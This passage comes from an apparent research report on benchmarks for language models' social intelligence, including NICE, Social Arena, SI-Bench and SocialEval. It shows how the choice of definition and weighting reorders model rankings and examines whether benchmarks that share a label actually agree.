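This gives 2 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 600 combinations. A language model turned them into scenes, using keywords from randomly chosen books to vary the plots. Automatic filters and human reviewers then removed unsuitable scenes, leaving 5,702. The variety is useful because models ranked differently on different kinds of scenes.

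Huang and colleagues used real conversations from an app, including slang and dialect. They looked for 12 kinds of difficult moment, such as sarcasm, rejection, or a question that tests how committed someone is. The language is more natural than in invented scenes, but the range of situations is narrow because most people on the app are trying to get closer to someone.

Both samples leave out situations that matter in ordinary life. Social Arena's filters remove serious illness and major betrayals, so it doesn't test how well a model would talk to a friend whose business partner has betrayed her. SI-Bench provides little evidence of how a model would handle a dispute at work.

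For NICE, Qi and colleagues used short situations that each target one ability. They avoided real conversations because those call for several abilities at once, which makes it hard to tell which one was missing when a model fails. Two researchers adapted 88 of the 137 situations from older tests and invented the other 49, nearly all with Chinese settings in mind. Because NICE tests each ability separately, it can't show whether a model can combine them.

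### Answering questions or acting

The old division between understanding and acting also separates NICE from Social Arena, since a model only ranks responses in NICE but has to write one in Social Arena. In one Social Arena scene, two former colleagues, Alex and Jamie, meet in a café. Alex's new company has just raised money, while Jamie's department keeps losing staff and he has worked three weekends in a row. The model writes Alex's private thoughts and then what Alex says and does next.

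Results from SI-Bench suggest that a model can outscore a person on one of the two kinds of task and score lower on the other. Huang and colleagues asked a psychology graduate student to do the same tasks as the models. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 8.04 out of 10 for working out the other person's motivation, and the student scored 5.68. For writing a reply, the student scored 6.40 and Gemini scored 5.94.

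Part of the first gap may come from how the test measured analysis. The raters gave top marks for deep analysis, and the models wrote longer, more detailed analyses than the student, who may have seen no need to spell everything out. The student's replies also scored slightly lower, at 6.13, when the student wrote out an analysis first. Explaining a social situation seems to be a different skill from handling it, at least when the explanation has to follow a set form.

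To defend the use of fixed options in SocialEval, Chen and colleagues had five models write their own next remark and asked annotators whether it resembled one of the options in the story. It did in 67% of cases in Chinese and 60% in English. When it did, the models usually chose the matching option. This supports the format to some extent, but in the other 33% of Chinese cases and 40% of English cases, the model would have said something that the story did not allow.

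Social Arena gives models more freedom, but only for one turn, so a model can't apologise if its remark upsets Jamie. SOTOPIA allows this because the conversation continues, but the outcome then depends partly on how the other character behaves.

### Deciding which answer is right

No calculation can settle what Alex should say to Jamie, so someone has to decide.

For NICE, one researcher wrote the situations and another wrote the responses, having already decided which would be best, middling and worst. Twelve trained evaluators who had not written any items then rated each item from 1 to 5 for clarity, neutrality and fit with the intended ability. The team revised items that scored below 3.5 and returned them to the evaluators who had marked them down, repeating this until every item passed. This process is good at removing confusing questions but less good at revealing honest disagreement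 about manners or morals, because the evaluators were mostly judging someone else's proposed ranking.

Wang and colleagues instead relied on preferences. They spent $132,400 recruiting and training annotators, about half of them native English speakers and half native Chinese speakers. At least three annotators compared each pair of answers and voted for one answer, "both good" or "both poor". All three agreed in 39% of cases, compared with the 6% that random voting would produce, so the votes clearly reflect shared standards. But in more than half of the comparisons that counted, one of the three disagreed with the verdict.

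The annotators' instructions also settled some disputed questions in advance. Annotators were asked to prefer more empathetic or persuasive replies, except when a character made a compromise that looked weak and caused trouble later, put personal gain ahead of the law, or sympathised with someone who had cheated or stolen. Morality therefore affects the scores, although Social Arena's definition of social intelligence does not include it. Wallach and colleagues had warned about putting part of a definition only in the annotation guidelines.

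In SocialEval, the screenwriters decided which actions succeed. If they thought a bullied student's teacher would ignore him, asking the teacher for help would count as a failure, even if most real teachers would step in. Chen and colleagues had inspectors check that each plot was believable, but a situation can have several believable outcomes, and the screenwriters needed only one.

### Turning answers into scores

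NICE gives a model a point only if it puts all three responses in the right order, which random guessing achieves one time in six. A model that recognises the best response but swaps the other two gets nothing, the same as one that ranks the worst response first. This rule rewards knowing which mistakes are serious, and a benchmark that asked only for the best response would not measure that.

Social Arena produces Elo ratings, which depend on who beats whom. If model A has a lead of d points over model B, the predicted chance that A wins a comparison is

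1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The rating doesn't measure whether either answer was good. Wang and colleagues report that critical comments outnumbered favourable ones on nearly all the points that annotators raised most often, so even the top-ranked model may handle many situations badly.

The two teams also differ from SOTOPIA in who does the scoring. Wang and colleagues decided against LLM judges, which are much cheaper than trained annotators, after finding that the judges agreed poorly with human experts.

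### Weighting the parts

Researchers who want one overall score from a test with several parts need a rule for combining them. Qi and colleagues used the Analytic Hierarchy Process. Experts compare two dimensions at a time, judging which is more important and by how much, and a calculation turns these judgements into weights. The process also detects experts who contradict themselves, for example by ranking A above B, B above C and C above A. Two of the nine experts were too inconsistent, so the team used only the other seven's judgements.

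Social understanding counts for 22% of the weighted total, communication for 16%, social perception for 14%, and moral and ethical intelligence for 3%. Without the weights, moral and ethical intelligence would count for nearly 12%, because 16 of the 137 items test it. Qi and colleagues report both weighted and unweighted scores, but their main comparison between models and people uses the unweighted ones.

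Chen and colleagues report separate scores for reaching goals and recognising abilities. Huang and colleagues also keep their two main scores, for analysis and replies, apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads the graduate student by about 1.5 points on average across the five parts of the analysis, but trails by about 0.5 on replies. A combined score could hide this difference, and would put the student ahead only if replies made up more than about three quarters of the total. An employer who needs a chatbot to talk to customers might well choose such a weight, but a psychologist interested in social understanding might not.

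### Choosing people to compare with

The human baseline is the score that a stated group of people gets on the same items. Qi and colleagues tested 14 native Chinese speakers who had at least an undergraduate education and no training for the test. These participants matched the experts' rankings 70.4% of the time, and five leading models averaged 75.1%. The scores alone can't show whether the models have overtaken educated adults, or whether educated adults disagree with the experts about three situations in ten and models are better at guessing what experts in psychology will approve of.

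The 20 graduate students who tried SocialEval did better than the models, reaching an average of 61.8% of the goals in Chinese, against 47.1% for the best model. But each student played only 14 stories, so a few unlucky choices could change a person's score a lot. SI-Bench's human baseline is a single person, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this may underestimate what human experts can do. Social Arena has no human contestants, so its ratings can't show how models compare with people.

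On a sample of Social IQa questions, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 70.8 out of 100, while the crowdworkers they hired averaged 55.8 and the best human result was 80.0. The same GPT-4 score could therefore be reported as AI beating people at social common sense or failing to, depending on whether it is compared with the average or the best human score.

### Defining social intelligence by results

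All these benchmarks depend on somebody's judgement about good social behaviour. Another approach is to put agents together, give each one something to gain and measure how much it gets. In general form, the social intelligence of an agent a is then

S(a) = Σ w(g, o) × R(a, g, o).

Here R is the average reward the agent earns in game g with other players o, and w is the weight given to that combination. The sum covers every combination in the test, and the weights add up to 1.

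The formula needs no list of abilities or answer key, but it does need weights, so researchers can still disagree about which games matter instead of which abilities matter. Suppose one agent averages 8 points in bargaining games and 2 in cooperation games, while another averages 4 and 7. With equal weights, the second agent wins by 5.5 to 5. If bargaining counts for 80%, the first wins by 6.8 to 4.6.

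In *Communicate-Predict-Act*, Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein (2026) define social intelligence as the ability to achieve objectives in settings that mix cooperation with competition, while communicating with others over time. They had eight language models play 928 games of two to five players. In each round, the players exchanged messages in pairs, privately predicted what the others would do, and then acted.

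There were five games. In the first, players form a coalition and agree how to divide the proceeds. In the second, they must settle on a single option although each prefers a different one. In the third, they share a resource that runs out if they take too much. In the fourth, called Survivor, players have ammunition and lives, and the last one standing wins. In the fifth, whoever names the highest number nobody else has chosen wins.

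Shoresh and colleagues used Elo ratings instead of adding up rewards as in the formula. The ratings were based on which of two models earned more, both when they played each other and when they played separately against identical opponents. The separate games are important for fairness because a player who ruins a cooperative game may still earn more than everyone else in it. Only a comparison with a separate, similar game shows how much reward was lost.

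GPT-5 had the highest rating, at 1603, and Mistral Small had the lowest, at 1420. The ratings predicted results better than chance but far from perfectly, and the lowest-rated model beat the highest-rated one about a quarter of the time. The differences between models shrank when the researchers removed the messages, which suggests that the games tested something to do with communication as well as the ability to calculate a good move.

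The researchers then looked for what successful players had in common. Influence over others and predictability were the best signs of success, while skill at predicting other players' actions was among the weakest. This casts some doubt on Social Arena's choice of inferring mental states as one of its three defining abilities, but it doesn't settle the question, because predicting moves in five games is a small part of understanding people. The games also involved no people, and the influence ratings came from an LLM judge that the researchers had checked only against another language model.

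### Is a successful manipulator socially intelligent?

These definitions differ on difficult cases, such as an office worker who reads colleagues accurately, flatters the manager, turns two rivals against each other and wins a promotion without being found out. Edward Thorndike would probably have called this person socially intelligent, since he said the confidence man needs the same talent as a politician.

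Under a reward-based definition, a manipulator who gets a promotion is socially intelligent. Survivor even tests betrayal directly. Manipulation may not help in every game, since other players can retaliate in later rounds. The success of predictable players suggests that secrecy was not usually the best policy in this set of games, but if it had been, the definition would have counted it as socially intelligent.

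SocialEval similarly rewards models for achieving the main character's goal at other people's expense in 20 of its 153 stories. Chen and colleagues found that models did worst in these stories and generally preferred positive behaviour even when it led to failure. A developer might welcome a model's reluctance to hurt people, but that reluctance lowers its goal score and therefore its measured social intelligence.

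In SI-Bench, a manipulative reply's score depends on how well it hides the manipulation. To earn full marks, a reply must steer the conversation and convey charm, but also encourage a healthy relationship in which both sides give and take. Raters see the messages but not what happens afterwards, so skilful flattery could earn a 10, while a threat would earn nothing.

Social Arena only partly guards against rewarding manipulation. Annotators can read the character's thoughts, and their instructions rule out illegal behaviour for personal gain. But they judge only what the character finally says and does, and turning two rivals against each other is usually legal. An annotator who disliked the scheme could vote against it, while another could admire how persuasive it was.

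NICE is the only one of the four with a separate dimension for morality, but a manipulator who knows what other people consider right could still get every item correct. Ranking a decent response first doesn't require any wish to behave decently. Even a manipulator who failed all the moral items and passed everything else would have a weighted score of 97%, well above the 78.1% of the best model that Qi and colleagues tested.

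If a colleague keeps a secret that she could have revealed to win a promotion, NICE gives credit for recognising that she should protect it, whereas a purely reward-based test counts only what she lost. In Social Arena, a model playing a furious character is supposed to stay furious, even if calming down would settle the argument. Losing an argument by staying in character would be unlikely to count as social intelligence under the other definitions.

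## A worked example: one set of results under three definitions

NICE has a separate score for each of its 11 dimensions, so a reader can keep the models' answers fixed, change only the definition of social intelligence, and see which model scores highest. The regrouping and arithmetic here are this report's illustration, not Qi and colleagues' analysis, and others could reasonably group the dimensions differently.

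Qi and colleagues ran the test three times on each of five leading models in April 2026, and gave it once to their 14 human participants. The table shows the percentage of items each ranked correctly and the weight the experts gave each dimension.

| Dimension | Expert weight | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Qwen3.6 Plus | Claude Opus 4.7 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
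| Social perception | 14% | 75.0 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 77.8 | 80.6 | 66.7 |
| Social understanding | 22% | 88.9 | 91.7 | 80.6 | 75.0 | 66.7 | 81.5 |
| Communication | 16% | 36.1 | 38.9 | 44.4 | 44.4 | 50.0 | 51.8 |
| Using emotional information | 11% | 100 | 100 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 94.4 | 82.7 |
| Relationship management | 5% | 82.1 | 92.3 | 84.6 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| Self-consistency | 5% | 80.6 | 66.7 | 80.6 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 58.3 |
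| Learning by observation | 8% | 55.6 | 72.2 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 69.4 | 60.7 |
| Learning from feedback | 8% | 88.9 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 80.6 | 66.7 | 68.5 |
| Sociocultural intelligence | 4% | 75.0 | 75.0 | 61.1 | 66.7 | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Social responsibility | 4% | 100 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 91.7 | 72.6 |
| Moral and ethical intelligence | 3% | 81.3 | 70.8 | 79.2 | 70.8 | 56.3 | 73.2 |

### Three definitions, three orders

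Three of the historical definitions that Weis and Süß collected correspond fairly well to some of these dimensions:

- Wedeck's definition, judging people's feelings, moods and motives correctly, fits social perception and social understanding.
- Moss and Hunt's definition, getting along with others, fits communication and relationship management.
- Cantor and Kihlstrom's definition, a fund of knowledge about the social world, fits sociocultural intelligence, social responsibility, and moral and ethical intelligence.

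Averaging the matching dimensions, with equal weights, gives these results:

| | Judging feelings and motives | Getting along with others | Social knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% (1st) | 66% (3rd) | 81% (2nd) |
| GPT-5.5 | 82% (2nd) | 59% (6th) | 85% (1st) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% (3rd) | 65% (4th) | 74% (3rd) |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 76% (4th) | 63% (5th) | 73% (4th) |
| People | 74% (5th) | 68% (1st) | 72% (5th) |
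| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74% (6th) | 67% (2nd) | 69% (6th) |

GPT-5.5 ranks first under one definition and last under another, based on the same answers. People score higher than all five models under the definition based on getting along with others, but under the other two definitions they score higher than only one model, Claude.

The first and third columns, though, differ only in the order of Gemini and GPT-5.5, so someone comparing people with models would get the same answer under either definition. Most of the reordering comes from communication, which is GPT-5.5's worst dimension and the only one on which people outscore every model.

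Even if researchers agreed on a definition, the order would still depend on which dimensions they counted under it. NICE puts four dimensions in its category of social interaction: communication, using emotional information, relationship management and self-consistency. If all four count as getting along with others, DeepSeek comes first with 75%, GPT-5.5 rises from last to second, and people fall from first to last with 69%. Social responsibility is also a doubtful fit for social knowledge, since it includes explaining one's reasoning and keeping secrets. Without it, people move up from fifth to third in social knowledge.

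The same choice arises within a single dimension. Communication covers six narrower abilities. Claude ranked every item on multi-turn conversation correctly and every item on nonverbal communication incorrectly, while Qwen did the opposite. Their communication scores, 50.0% for Claude and 44.4% for Qwen, therefore depend partly on how many items of each kind the test includes.

### When two models change places

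Choosing a definition amounts to choosing weights, with a weight of zero for anything the definition leaves out. If a test has n parts, the composite score is

C = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

where each s is the score on one part and each w is its weight. No weight is negative, and together they add up to 1. Model A's lead over model B is then the weighted sum of their differences:

w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + wₙ(aₙ − bₙ).

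The two models change places when this sum changes sign.

Take Claude and GPT-5.5, and suppose that only communication and social responsibility count. Claude leads by 13.9 points on communication, and GPT-5.5 leads by 8.3 points on social responsibility. If communication has weight w, Claude's overall lead is

13.9w − 8.3(1 − w).

This is zero when w is about 0.37. GPT-5.5 wins 84% to 81% when communication has a quarter of the weight, and Claude wins 71% to 68% when it has half.

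*The General Stability of Ranking* (2026) describes one way to measure a ranking's stability, as the share of all possible weightings that produce it. By that measure Claude has the stronger claim, because it leads for more than 60% of the possible values of w. But this measure counts extreme weightings as much as sensible ones, and someone who cares mostly about confidentiality has no reason to mind that most other weightings favour Claude.

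Some comparisons cannot be reversed by changing the weights. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, prove that if A scores at least as well as B on every part, no weighting can put A behind B. If B is better on any part, giving that part all the weight will put B ahead.

Readers can't tell which case applies from the size of the overall gap. Foster and colleagues show this with the Human Development Index, which at the time was a simple average of scores for health, education and standard of living. In 2004 Australia led Sweden by 0.006, and Ireland led Canada by the same amount. Australia scored higher than Sweden on all three parts, so no weighting could reverse their order. Canada scored higher than Ireland on health, so giving health enough weight would put Canada ahead. Across 177 countries, about 70% of pairs would keep their order under any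 weights.

In NICE, no model is at least as good as another on all 11 dimensions, and the same holds for comparisons between models and people. Gemini comes closest, since it matches or beats both Qwen and Claude on everything except communication. Language models aren't necessarily more uneven than countries, because it is harder to match or beat another on 11 parts than on three.

### What the experts' weights do

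On the whole test, Gemini scores 78.8% and GPT-5.5 scores 78.6% without the expert weights. Each model gave 411 answers over its three runs, so the gap is one answer. With the weights, Gemini leads by 78.1% to 76.0%, a gap about ten times as large.

Nearly half of the increase comes from moral and ethical intelligence. GPT-5.5 is more than ten points ahead there, but the experts gave this area far less weight than its share of the items. They also gave less weight to self-consistency, another of GPT-5.5's strengths, and more to social perception and social understanding, where Gemini is ahead. A panel that gave more weight to moral and ethical intelligence could have brought the two models level again with the same items.

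Foster and colleagues measure how much the weights can change before a lead disappears. Their formula is A / (A + B), where A is the lead under the chosen weights and B is the largest lead the rival could get under any weights. For Gemini's lead over GPT-5.5, A is 2.1 points and B is 13.9 points, which is GPT-5.5's advantage on self-consistency. The result is 0.13, so the two models would tie if 13% of the total weight moved to self-consistency and all the other weights shrank in proportion. Self-consistency would then count for nearly 18% instead of 5%. Gemini's lead over Qwen is much more robust, at 0.55. Qwen would catch up only if communication made up more than 60% of social intelligence, which few psychologists would accept.

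With or without the experts' weights, Gemini ranks first overall, followed by GPT-5.5, DeepSeek, Qwen, Claude and people. So leaving out whole dimensions, as the three historical definitions do, matters more here than how the experts weighted the full set.

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, found something similar on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked 4,576 models by their average on six benchmarks. When they weighted the benchmarks at random 10,000 times, the top model changed in 38% of cases, or 12% if the weights stayed close to equal. But the choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than the weights did. The best selection of four benchmarks almost reproduced the full ranking, while the worst gave a noticeably different one.

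Rankings can also be quite stable. *StoreBench* (2026) tests how well AI agents run an online store and combines business results, reliability and continuity into a composite score. Under three different weightings, the same four models led in the same order and the same model came last. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), a test of whether models change their register when prompted to, the top four models stayed the same under every scoring rule tried, but the order of the first three depended on the weights.

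The likely explanation is how closely the parts agree. If models that do well on one part also do well on the others, it hardly matters which part counts most. In *ReLE*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) ranked 304 models under three weightings that favoured general language ability, professional knowledge or reasoning. On average, a model's best and worst places were 11.4 apart, compared with about 5 on two older Chinese benchmarks whose parts correlate more strongly. Eleven places is not a large shift among 304 models, many of which probably have similar scores, but Gemini 3 Pro fell from first to twelfth. The definition of social intelligence therefore matters most when its possible components are only weakly correlated, as psychologists have often found them to be.

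### Twelve items per dimension

All these comparisons take the scores at face value. Most of NICE's dimensions have only 12 items, however (relationship management has 13, and moral and ethical intelligence has 16), and another 12 items of the same kind could have given quite different scores. The standard error estimates how much a score would typically vary from one such set to another. For a proportion p of correct answers on N items, it is roughly

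√(p(1 − p) / N).

A score of 75% on 12 items has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 12) = 0.125, or 12.5 points. Claude's 13.9-point lead on communication is hardly larger than that. It is equivalent to fewer than two items, and GPT-5.5's lead on social responsibility is equivalent to one. If Claude had got one more social responsibility item right in all three runs, the two models would have tied on that measure, and Claude would have won under any weighting that included communication.

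Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that even this formula understates the uncertainty for tests this small. GPT-5.5 got every social responsibility item right, so the formula gives it a standard error of zero, as though it could never fail such an item. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which for 12 correct answers out of 12 runs from about 76% to 100%. For communication, the Wilson intervals are about 16% to 63% for GPT-5.5 and 25% to 75% for Claude.

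Running the test three times does little to help. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes variation in a model's answers to the same question from variation due to the choice of questions. Repeated runs reduce only the first kind, and NICE had little of it. Across all pairings of a model with a communication item, the model was right all three times or wrong all three times in 78% of cases.

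The same point applies to the finding that people are better than models at communication. Qi and colleagues put the average gap at 9.0 points, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 17.0. The interval accounts for variation among the 14 people and among the 15 model runs, but it treats the 12 items as fixed. The result is therefore fair evidence that people do better on these items, but much weaker evidence that they would do better on others.

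The models' averages under the three definitions are somewhat steadier because they cover 24, 25 and 40 items. Their standard errors are still around 5 to 9 points, and all but one of the gaps between neighbours in the three rankings are smaller than 5. Wang found that when two models take the same test, the difference between their scores usually has about the same standard error as one score alone. Claude's 8-point lead over GPT-5.5 at getting along with others is therefore about one standard error, and researchers usually want about two. GPT-5.5's 17-point lead on social knowledge meets that threshold, but it is the largest of all the gaps between models under the three definitions, and the largest of many gaps will often look impressive by chance.

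So these rankings can't establish which model is more socially intelligent, even for someone who accepts one of the definitions. They do show that the ranking depends on the definition, since that follows from the arithmetic for these answers, however few items there were. A longer test would make the scores more precise, but it wouldn't settle which definition to use. With 1,200 items per dimension, the standard error of a 75% score would fall from 12.5 percentage points to about 1.3. If the scores stayed the same, GPT-5.5 would then clearly be the best of the five models at social knowledge and the worst at getting along with others.

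## Whether benchmarks with the same label agree

The published results don't allow a proper check of whether NICE and Social Arena rank models in much the same order, because none of the nine models that Wang and colleagues discuss by name is among the five that Qi and colleagues tested. Even if all five overlapped, a comparison would prove little, because anything short of near-perfect agreement could easily be luck. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, and two unrelated tests would give the same order, or orders that differ by one swap between neighbours, about once in 24 tries.

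Researchers have made this kind of comparison on a larger scale for other labels, such as reasoning and bias. The comparison requires more than a single correlation, because two tests' scores can correlate for reasons unrelated to their label. For example, both tests may be multiple-choice, or the largest models may do better at everything.

### Separating the construct from the method

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) introduced a design that psychologists later applied to social intelligence. Researchers measure each construct by more than one method and put all the correlations in one table, called a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

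Suppose researchers test many models on social intelligence and arithmetic. They measure each construct with a multiple-choice test and a free-response test graded by an LLM judge. The correlations in this table are invented.

| | Social, multiple-choice | Arithmetic, multiple-choice | Social, free answer | Arithmetic, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social, multiple-choice | (.90) | | | |
| Arithmetic, multiple-choice | .45 | (.92) | | |
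| Social, free answer | .65 | .25 | (.85) | |
| Arithmetic, free answer | .20 | .70 | .40 | (.88) |

- The figures in brackets show each test's reliability and should be the highest in the table.
- The .65 and .70 link tests of the same construct that use different methods. They are the convergent evidence and should be well above zero.
- The .45 and .40 link tests of different constructs that use the same method. They should be lower than .65 and .70.
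- The .25 and .20 link tests with neither construct nor method in common, and should be the lowest.

Here the tests pass. There is still a method effect, because sharing a format raises the correlation between social intelligence and arithmetic from a little over .2 to a little over .4. If the two social tests had correlated at only .25 and the two multiple-choice tests at .65, format would have mattered more than the construct. (Campbell and Fiske also wanted the constructs to relate to one another in the same pattern under every method, but checking this takes at least three constructs.)

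Scores on tests for people often depend more on the method than on the construct, as they did in most of the studies that Campbell and Fiske collected. Their classic example of a failed test was the George Washington Social Intelligence Test. In data from 1936, three of its parts correlated at .23 to .31 with one another, but at .29 to .40 with parts of a mental alertness test that used different kinds of task.

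Campbell and Fiske recognised that what counts as method depends on what the tester wants to measure. This is a problem when the construct is contested. Someone who defines social intelligence as understanding people could treat choosing a reply and writing one as two formats for the same test, but for someone who defines it as acting well, only the written reply tests it. If the two tests gave conflicting results, the first person would attribute the conflict to the test format, while the second would conclude that the tests measure different constructs.

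### Comparing 56 benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted this approach to AI. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen test capabilities, which they sorted into reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation. The other 39 test safety, under seven labels that include bias, privacy, ethics and the refusal of harmful requests. They then dropped eight benchmarks, leaving 48. On four of the eight, the best models scored too close to the typical model. For the other four, a check against older published results suggested that the rankings depended on answer format.

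Benchmark authors describe their aims in different and often loose terms, so Desai and colleagues assigned most of the labels themselves, grouping similar descriptions and using an earlier survey's categories where they could. They labeled both one benchmark's "safety discrimination capabilities" and another's "content safety" as safety detection. The reasoning label covers school mathematics, law-school admission questions, commonsense inference and deciding whether two database records refer to the same thing. Low agreement can therefore also mean that a label is too broad.

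To compare rankings, the researchers used the Spearman correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. ρ is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. If two tests rank five models in the same order, except that first and second are swapped and so are fourth and fifth, then Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = .80.

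Rankings throw away the answers to individual questions, so Desai and colleagues also fitted an item response model, a standard tool in educational testing. The one-parameter version gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. The chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. One more unit of ability raises this to 73%, and two more raise it to 88%. The curve has the same shape as the Elo formula, with a question in place of the opposing model. It is a simplification because it treats every question as equally good at separating strong models from weak ones.

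For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers fitted the statistical model twice, once giving each AI model a single ability for both benchmarks and once giving it a separate ability for each. They held back a fifth of the answers and checked which version predicted them better. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. If separate abilities hardly improve AUC, one ability describes both benchmarks about as well as two.

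This analysis covered the 37 benchmarks with simple right-or-wrong scoring. The average improvements were:

| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | .002 |
| Both over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) | .010 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | .011 |
| Both reasoning | .016 |
| Both refusal | .021 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | .062 |

### Labels that don't match the scores

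Correlations between benchmarks with the same safety label were often near zero for refusal, safety detection and bias, and some were negative. On average, same-label correlations were .29 lower for safety benchmarks than for capability benchmarks. In the item response model, the gain from separate abilities was also larger for safety (.032) than for capabilities (.012). Treating two of these bias scores as interchangeable because they share a label would be an example of the jingle fallacy.

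The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Summarisation was distinct, but among the other benchmarks, two with different labels correlated as strongly on average as two with the same label. The table shows this for reasoning and knowledge. Treating two benchmarks as tests of separate abilities helped slightly less when one was labelled reasoning and the other knowledge than when both were labelled reasoning. A company that reports a reasoning score and a knowledge score as two achievements may therefore be counting much the same thing twice.

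These results hold for both older and newer models. The researchers repeated the analysis separately on the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later. The gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was .21 for the older group and .38 for the newer one.

For reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a label did. Desai and colleagues predicted the correlation between two benchmarks from whether they shared a label and whether they shared a format (multiple-choice, free answers that must match a key, or free answers marked by an LLM judge). The coefficient was .275 for sharing a format and .138 for sharing a label.

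When the researchers distinguished only between LLM judges and all other formats, the coefficient for format rose to .526 and the one for the label fell to about zero. This result is less reliable because LLM judges marked all but one of the refusal benchmarks in this comparison and none of the others, so separating benchmarks by whether they used an LLM judge was almost the same as separating them by whether they tested refusal. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, grouped with other multiple-choice tests, but a single benchmark is weak evidence. Recognising the safer of two options may also be a different skill from refusing a request.

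The bias benchmarks offer a cleaner comparison, because several of them score gender and race separately. If those scores reflected gender bias and racial bias, gender scores from two benchmarks should agree better than the gender and race scores from one benchmark. Instead, the scores from one benchmark agreed better, by a margin of .72. This may be due to format, or to each benchmark applying its own concept of bias to both groups.

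### A bias test that tracks reasoning

BBQ, one of the bias benchmarks, includes questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or may just be bad at noticing when information is missing.

BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with the reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks, by .15 on average (95% interval .07 to .23). The other bias benchmarks agree poorly among themselves, but a bias test should still correlate more strongly with them than with reasoning benchmarks. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark result reported with the releases of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An improvement in that score could reflect better reasoning and no change in bias.

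A second case is less clearly a fault. DecodingTrust's fairness test gives a model someone's age, education, race and gender, and has it predict whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. Models lose marks if their predictions differ between groups. Scores on this test correlated more strongly with scores on knowledge benchmarks than on bias benchmarks, but the correlation was negative, so more knowledgeable models tended to do worse. Desai and colleagues suggest that these models may know more about real inequalities in pay and use that knowledge. Doing so is bias if fairness means equal predictions for each group, but it may not be if fairness means equally accurate predictions.

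### Refusal and over-refusal

A model that refuses every request gets full marks on a refusal test, but it is useless because it won't answer harmless questions either, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Researchers introduced over-refusal benchmarks to detect this failure.

Models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal, with an average correlation of −.42, and treating the two as separate abilities helped more than it did for any other combination of labels. The over-refusal scores came from benchmarks that also supply refusal scores, using the same format and the same kind of judge for both. A shared method would normally raise the correlation, so a negative one is good evidence that the scores reflect something besides method.

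Campbell and Fiske wrote that "one cannot define without implying distinctions". The definition of over-refusal names the neighbouring concept from which it is distinguished, and implies that a model that refuses everything will score high on a test of one and low on a test of the other. An equally useful definition of social intelligence would describe a model that reasons well but is socially inept, and identify the questions that model should get wrong.

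The definition may not fully explain the .062. The two tests reward opposite behaviour, so a general readiness to refuse would raise scores on one and lower them on the other, even without two separate abilities. The item response model can't represent this, because its formula assumes that more ability always makes a correct answer more likely. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores of some other benchmarks for this reason, but they don't describe doing so for over-refusal.

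Benchmarks for the same behaviour can disagree even when that behaviour is clearly defined. It is usually obvious whether a model has refused a request, yet refusal benchmarks have ranked models differently. The definition of refusal doesn't settle which requests a model should refuse, and the benchmarks differ on that.

### Interpreting agreement and disagreement

Two benchmarks may show low agreement because of a bad test or, as Cronbach and Meehl recognised, because of how the construct is defined. Desai and colleagues say the lack of precise definitions limited their own analysis for this reason.

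One team might define gender bias as treating two job applicants differently when only their gender differs, and another as choosing more men than women overall. Their tests could then rank models differently without either being wrong. If both teams state their definitions, readers can see that the tests may disagree for this reason, though not which definition is better.

Some useful scores combine things that need not correlate. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to check newborn babies. It adds up five signs, including pulse and skin colour, because each matters to the baby's health. If social intelligence is a collection of this kind, its parts can correlate weakly without a problem, but anyone who reports a total score needs a reason for including each part. Correlations can be weak even within one benchmark. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional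 intelligence, accuracy on pairwise choices correlated at −.04 and .03 with two scores for identifying emotions. Those correlations are based on single conversations, which are noisier than a model's average, so they may understate the connection.

High agreement is just as hard to interpret. Among children aged four to sixteen, height correlates with vocabulary because older children have more of both. Model size could play the part of age here. The models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the smallest will do badly at most things. One check is to ask how much two tests x and y still agree after allowing for general ability g:

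(r_xy − r_xg × r_yg) / √((1 − r_xg²)(1 − r_yg²)).

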